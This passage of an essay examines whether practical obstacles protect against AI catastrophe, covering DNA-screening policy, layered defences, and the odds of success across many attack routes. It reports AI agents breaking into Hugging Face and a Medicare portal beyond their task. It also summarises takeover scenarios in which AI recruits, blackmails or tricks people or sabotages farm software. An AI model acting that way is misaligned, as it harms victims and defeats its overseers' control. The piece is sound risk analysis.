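Built obstacles, which people create on purpose, can stop the first user as well as the average one. A bank that asks for proof of identity turns away applicants who have none. Agents failed completely at this step in AISI's tests. The bank also keeps a record that connects the account to someone the police can find. This may deter people who could have passed the check, but only if they care about getting caught.

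Companies that make synthetic DNA compare ordered sequences with those of known pathogens and toxins, Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. If they find a match, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The practice goes back to 2002, when researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes American screening since then as a series of reactive steps.

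Most of these steps were voluntary. Gammack, whose company supplies DNA, says screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. Insurers had the same problem, but here the companies have asked the government to solve it. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that in June 2026, American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. A binding rule would impose the same costs on every competitor. It could also favour the companies that help write it, and Hopkins (2026) lists this risk, known as regulatory capture, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*.

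The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, describes it in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
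- verify its customers;
- report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The machines must refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorised. NIST will also test suppliers itself, whereas the government previously relied largely on suppliers' assurances. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to supervise their staff.

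The policy gets its force from federal funding. Bills in both chambers of Congress would legally require suppliers to screen, a change NTI supports. Foreign suppliers that want American customers would also have to meet the rules. Hopkins thinks this might spread screening around the world through economic incentives instead of diplomacy.

### Several layers of defence

RAND (2026) treats DNA screening as one part of a larger strategy against biological attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. The strategy combines nine measures because RAND's researchers assume that somebody could get past any one of them. In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra, who led the work, groups the measures into four lines of defence. The first limits access to dangerous information, through safeguards in AI models and special access for approved users. The second controls materials, the third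 detects misuse early, and the fourth is a fast response that includes identifying who was responsible.

Different layers of protection work against different people. Guerra thinks model safeguards might stop someone acting alone but wouldn't slow a state with a sophisticated weapons programme, though the likelihood of exposure might deter it. She also wants legitimate scientists to keep access to powerful tools, as they already have access to human genome data through managed-access schemes. This seems necessary for practical reasons as well as fairness, since researchers who find a safeguard unbearable will press for its removal.

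Suppose a plan has to get past three independent checks, and each stops 70% of attempts. Then $0.3^3$, or 2.7%, of attempts get through all three. If neglect lowers the share each check stops to 50%, 12.5% get through, nearly five times as many. The numbers are invented, and real checks aren't fully independent, since one budget cut could weaken all three.

### Which obstacles need upkeep

Some institutional obstacles last because removing them takes work. Others last only while somebody works to keep them.

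| Obstacle | What happens if nobody attends to it |
|---|---|
| Old habits and ways of organising work | They persist, because many people would have to change together |
| Licences required by law | They persist until lawmakers act, but may not cover new kinds of work |
| Liability | It persists, but restrains firms less as agents make fewer costly mistakes |
| Distrust | It tends to fade as people get used to a system, and can return after an accident |
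| Identity checks | They weaken as forgeries improve |
| Voluntary screening | It erodes as competitors save money by skipping it |
| Mandatory screening | It weakens without inspectors, funding and up-to-date lists |

Unfortunately, the obstacles that take the least effort to maintain are mostly ones that delay useful work. A hospital's outdated clinics will delay the use of an AI radiologist for years with no effort from anyone, but they won't stop someone who wants to cause harm. The checks designed to stop that person need staff and money.

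Even a maintained check can be updated late. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the 2024 US screening framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement came 15 months after the deadline and won't be fully in force until October 2027. A future administration can change it, and NIST's duties under it depend on available funding.

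A good list of dangerous sequences also doesn't guarantee that suppliers use it well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants ordinary customers to get DNA cheaply and easily, and would-be attackers to remain unsure which suppliers might let an order through, so that every attempt would be risky even before all suppliers screen equally well.

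The new policy calls for a review at least every four years, while NTI wants a law requiring officials to review the rules every two years. Developers release new models every few months, so either schedule would be too slow if the rules had to change for each new model. NIST can update its list and tests between reviews if Congress keeps funding the staff who do this work.

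## The argument that practical obstacles protect us, premise by premise

Many people find practical obstacles reassuring. Set out as an argument, the reassurance has four premises:

1. A catastrophe requires real-world capability.
2. Reasoning alone can't supply it.
3. The missing parts, such as skill, money, machines and permission, come slowly.
4. People would notice and respond in the meantime.

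The conclusion is that the danger is small, or at least manageable. Each premise is true of only some dangers, and the argument works only when all four are true of the same danger.

### Harm done through computers

In 2023 the economics writer Noah Smith argued that language models couldn't destroy humanity by themselves, because they could only talk to people. He still thinks this was right about the chatbots of the time. But in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written in early 2026, he says he overlooked that computer code is also a language, and that models would learn to write and run programs with little human help.

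He gives famine as an example of what this makes possible. Nearly all tractors, harvesters and food-processing machines in rich countries run on software, and he expects AI to write that software before long. An AI system could then stop the machines with a malicious update, without needing any robots, and he thinks people would begin to starve within weeks.

"Within weeks" seems too fast, since countries store grain and a broken harvester matters little outside harvest season. Smith himself ranks this below other dangers because several companies make AI systems, so people could ask a different system to repair the software. That wouldn't help if the systems colluded, or if the saboteur locked everyone else out.

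He also worries that people will forget how to do such repairs themselves. He cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which programmers who learned a new tool with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz minutes later than those who had coded by hand. This is some evidence that AI weakens learning, but it does little to show whether anybody could repair a tractor's software in ten years.

The example is, strictly speaking, consistent with the premise, because stopping a harvester is a result outside the computer and so takes real-world capability. But farmers have already supplied the physical part by buying machines that depend on software, and the only obstacle left is the machines' computer security.

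The damage also depends on how many machines fail at once. A hospital whose systems fail can send patients to the next hospital, unless that hospital's systems have failed too. Willison (2023) quotes Jan Leike, then an alignment lead at OpenAI, who warned that a rush to put language models everywhere would set us up for "a lot of correlated failures". Schneier (2023), in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, similarly worries about class breaks, in which one flaw lets an attacker into every machine of the same type.

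Real incidents have been far milder. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently related to the test they were taking. The attack is good evidence that agents can break into a real company without hands or a legal name, but much weaker evidence that they could cause a catastrophe that way.

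### People and machines as hands

People who think intelligence isn't enough often point to the Manhattan Project. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don’t Seem to Understand Intelligence* cites historian Alex Wellerstein's calculation that Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, accounted for only 4% of the project's cost of almost $2 billion. The plants that produced uranium and plutonium took 80%. But work that accounts for a small share of the cost can still be indispensable, and physicists had helped persuade the government to pay for the rest.

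Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objects to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals in many domains because, he says, that would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. The objection is a good reason not to assume that a very intelligent system would automatically be powerful. But Stalin did almost none of the physical work himself, so his career also shows how much someone can do by giving instructions, if other people obey.

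Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence would find people to obey it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, and its online resources include a reply to people who think a digital mind would be stuck inside its computer. According to *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, an AI system with internet access could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or just asking. Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples:

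- crime bosses have run their empires from prison;
- when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model that flattered its users, many of them demanded it back, though it hadn't tried to win supporters;
- a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

They add that the system could do anything a remote worker or a hacker can do, and that it could take over robots by hacking or deception, or companies might give it robots. They also think a superintelligence might not need robots, only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

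The examples show that software can get people to act, but those people gave up little. They spent an evening going to a parade or a few minutes complaining about a lost chatbot. The crime bosses got much more from their helpers, but they had usually built their organisations before they went to prison, and their subordinates knew they would be punished if they disobeyed. An agent that asks strangers to do something dangerous starts without an organisation or an established threat of punishment.

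Willing helpers may also lack the necessary skill. Trained staff at Stepnogorsk, the Soviet anthrax plant, worked beside the weapon's designers and still needed three years of experiments to adapt the process. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a superintelligence would need far fewer experiments. Perhaps it would, but then their case depends on how far reasoning can replace experiments, and examples of people who followed instructions don't help to settle that.

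The premise is true if "alone" means without any people or machines. But an agent with money and an internet connection isn't alone in that sense, so the more important question is how many helpers it would need. A single attack might need only a few, vastly fewer than replacing humanity would. In the magazine discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee consider what AI systems would need to keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track this number because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover.

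Lee doubts that it will fall that far for a long time. He says robots may do 99% of a job, but somebody has to do the last 1%, and that work is spread all over the world. If the system needs a resource from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine. He agrees that AI could run a society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace the workers, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

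This dependence protects against an AI system with the goal of outliving humanity, because wiping out humanity would destroy the system's supply of electricity and spare parts. It doesn't protect against a human attacker, or against a system whose goals don't depend on its own survival.

### How slowly the missing parts come

In July 2026 Noah Smith published an essay that treats superintelligence as already here and asks why so little has changed. People still commute, sit in front of computers and collect their pay. Productivity growth has been fairly good but not amazing. One explanation, from the writer Ruxandra Teslo, is that governance and other frictions hold AI back. Another is that more intelligence brings diminishing returns. François Chollet, who designs tests of AI, compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, where further work hardly matters once the ball is nearly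 spherical.

A simpler explanation, from a reader, is that building physical things takes time and good models had existed for only about a year. The world would have looked much the same in July 2026 whether delays typically last three years or thirty. So the lack of change is good evidence against delays of a few months, but it doesn't show whether to expect a few years or several decades.

Smith also describes how AI could shorten the delays. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith argues that nobody can steal this technology because the know-how consists of countless small tricks spread among many employees, who don't always realise they are using them. But a company could record its workers with smart glasses and gloves, add sensors to its plant,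 and have AI suggest one small improvement after another. Many would fail, and the company would keep the ones that worked.

After a reader objected that recordings capture what people do but not why, Smith told readers that the whole essay was speculative. His method also requires a working plant and an owner who lets the AI system experiment on it. It could therefore help a manufacturer catch up with Zeiss, but it would not help a small group in hiding.

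Other people expect the delays to be short. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes what he calls the superintelligence perspective. Its supporters think AI will take over most AI research within a few years and that superintelligence will quickly follow. They expect superintelligence to transform the world very soon afterward, perhaps with a century of technological progress in a decade. Amodei forecasts a similar pace for biology, though he expects experiments to prevent anything much faster.

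Cotra and Lee give different estimates of the delay. Cotra thinks AI that needs no humans is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of the gap between Cotra and Lee comes from whether they think hardware or software is holding robots back. Cotra suspects it is software. Figure's test in 30 homes supports her, because extra training made the same robot far more successful. Lee points to sidewalk robots that deliver lunch, which worked well when he wrote about them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. He attributes this to some mix of engineering, maintenance and thin profits. A humanoid robot whose elbow motor wore out every week would be a poor investment even if its software were excellent.

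They also disagree about tacit knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI on much of this know-how, because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. Her first answer is convincing for the chip plants themselves, but less so for their thousands of obscure suppliers, where automation is less profitable.

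Even under Cotra's forecast, AI would depend on people for years, so the premise looks fairly safe in the near term for factories and robots. It looks much weaker for other missing parts, because an agent with a funded wallet can already buy some computing power in minutes and post a job on a hiring platform the same day.

### Whether people would notice in time

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that dangerous machines won't arrive without warning, because less intelligent and merely unpleasant ones will come first. Schneier quoted him in 2023 and agreed that we would see new security risks "coming long before they get here".

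Two incidents in 2026 tested this. One was the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the government agency Services Australia. The Hugging Face dates come from Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), and the Medicare dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

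| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| The agents get in | Main attack from 8 July, with its peak on 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI finds out | 20 July, day 12 | By 12 August, day 55 |
| The victim finds out | By 16 July, day 8 | OpenAI's email of 10 September, day 84 |
| OpenAI's role reaches the public or the government's leaders | Public on 21 July, day 13 | Prime Minister's office nine days after the email, day 93 |

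OpenAI didn't notice either intrusion while it was happening. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, it found that its own agents were responsible. In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the intrusion only because OpenAI reported it. OpenAI emailed the report to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day.

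As Brooks would expect, the unpleasant machines came first and there were warning signs, but nobody understood them in time to prevent the Hugging Face attack. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

In defence of the premise, neither incident did much damage, and people did respond. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and says it now monitors its agents much more closely. Australia has set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. People would also notice a large attack much sooner than a few copied files. But they might notice it only because the harm had begun, which would be too late if it was irreversible.

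Whether a delay is long enough depends on how quickly people use it. Say the missing parts take a time $D$ to arrive, people need $N$ to notice the danger, and they need another $R$ to do something effective. The delay protects them if

$$D > N + R.$$

In the Medicare case, $N$ was 93 days for the Prime Minister's office. If the effective response is a law passed in 2027, $N + R$ is at least six months. That is fast enough if the danger requires a robot-run chip industry, which would take many years to build, but far too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which peaked less than a week after it began.

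People may also notice an attack and do little about it. In August, Schneier asked why the United States wasn't charging OpenAI under its main computer crime law. He compared the attack to the Morris worm, a 1988 program that was also an escaped experiment, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The lack of charges may be partly because OpenAI didn't intend the attack, and the law is mostly about people who break in on purpose. If so, the law isn't well suited to agents that do things their developers didn't intend.

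### Counting the routes

Even if every obstacle is difficult, the danger may not be small, because there may be many ways to cause the same harm. A *route* is one complete sequence of steps that would lead to a given harmful outcome. Suppose a route has five steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each. The chance of completing the route is

$$0.5^5 \approx 3\%.$$

Now suppose there are twenty such routes, all independent, and somebody tries each of them once. The chance that at least one succeeds is

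$$1 - (1 - 0.5^5)^{20} \approx 47\%.$$

With a hundred routes it would be 96%. Someone who examines each route separately could be right that each one is unlikely and still badly underestimate the combined probability.

The result is different if all twenty routes share a step, such as getting a particular material that only a few suppliers sell. If the attacker fails at that step, every route fails, so the chance is

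$$0.5 \times \left[1 - (1 - 0.5^4)^{20}\right] \approx 36\%.$$

More routes can't raise this above 50%, because the attacker still has to get past the shared step. This makes a shared obstacle much more valuable to defenders than a separate one:

| What the defenders do | Chance that some route succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% |
| Halve the chance of passing one separate step, on one route | 36% |
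| Halve the chance of passing one separate step, on all twenty routes | 24% |
| Close 13 of the 20 routes completely | 18% |
| Halve the chance of passing the shared step | 18% |

But the defenders must be sure that the step is shared. If five of the twenty routes avoid it, blocking it completely still leaves a 15% chance of success. DNA screening, for instance, protects only against plans that involve ordering DNA. A model's refusal to help with dangerous requests affects every plan that uses that model, but an attacker may be able to switch to another.

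The calculation with independent routes assumes that we learn nothing about the other routes when one fails. This would be false if one unknown fact, such as how capable the AI system is, affected them all. Suppose the chance of passing is the same for every step and is equally likely to be 30% or 70%, so the average is still 50%. With twenty routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5% in the first case and 97% in the second. The average of the two is 51%, which is close to the original 47% but far from the chance in either case. Finding out which case we are in would be much more useful than refining the average.

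The calculation also assumes that nobody reacts to failed attempts. If people noticed the attempts and stopped them after ten failures, the chance of success would be 27% instead of 47%. A quick response therefore works like a shared obstacle, since it can close routes that nobody has tried yet, including some the defenders hadn't thought of.

### Which premise each camp rejects

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do. This fits the disputes about whether reasoning can supply the missing parts and how quickly those parts will come. It fits the other two premises less well, because people with the same forecasts of AI could still disagree about how much damage a software failure would do or how fast a government would respond to an email.

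| Camp | Where it departs from the argument |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Reasoning can supply the missing parts, because a superintelligence would recruit people and take over machines |
| Karnofsky | A large population of AI systems could recruit people, and companies will hand over much of the physical access themselves |
| Supporters of the superintelligence perspective | The missing parts will come quickly once superintelligence exists |
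| Noah Smith | AI will need people for physical work for years, but some catastrophes don't require robots |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | They largely accept that the missing parts come slowly, but their case for safety doesn't depend on it |

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI aren't able to build superintelligence, so he doesn't fit in the table. If he is right, Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario won't happen, and we don't need to ask how a superintelligence would find helpers. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't superintelligent, so his view is much less reassuring about harm through computers.

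Smith is sceptical about sudden change but worried about catastrophe. He most fears that someone will use AI to commit mass murder, which could happen while the economy still looked much as it does today. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), he doubted that debates about AI safety should centre on whether AI will rapidly improve itself. That doubt makes sense for the danger he fears most, since an attacker only needs a system good enough for one plan, whether or not it can design a better successor.
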